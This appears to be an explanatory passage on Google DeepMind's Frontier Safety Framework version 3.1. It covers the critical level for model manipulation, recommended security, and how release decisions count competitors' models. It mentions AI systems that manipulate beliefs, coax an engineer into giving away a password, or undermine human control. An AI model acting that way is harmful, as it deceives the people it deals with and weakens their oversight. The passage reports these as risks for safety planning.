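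Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the manipulation category in version 3.1, which dates from April and is the newest version Google DeepMind lists. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that adds expected harm on a severe scale. The added harm is measured against a world without generative AI, so a model wouldn't reach this level just by matching what fraudsters already do. Google calls this level exploratory. Version 3.1 has an earlier warning level for weapons and another for AI systems that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation.

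Google recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that greatly helps hackers. It advises against stricter measures that would hold back innovation, because harm from manipulation tends to come more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Journalists and opponents do have time to respond when the target is public opinion. There is less time when the target is an engineer, who can give away a password in a minute.

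When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may also consider what other companies have already released. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google's model adds little risk. Each company can correctly reason this way and release its model, but the total risk remains as high as the least careful company has made it.
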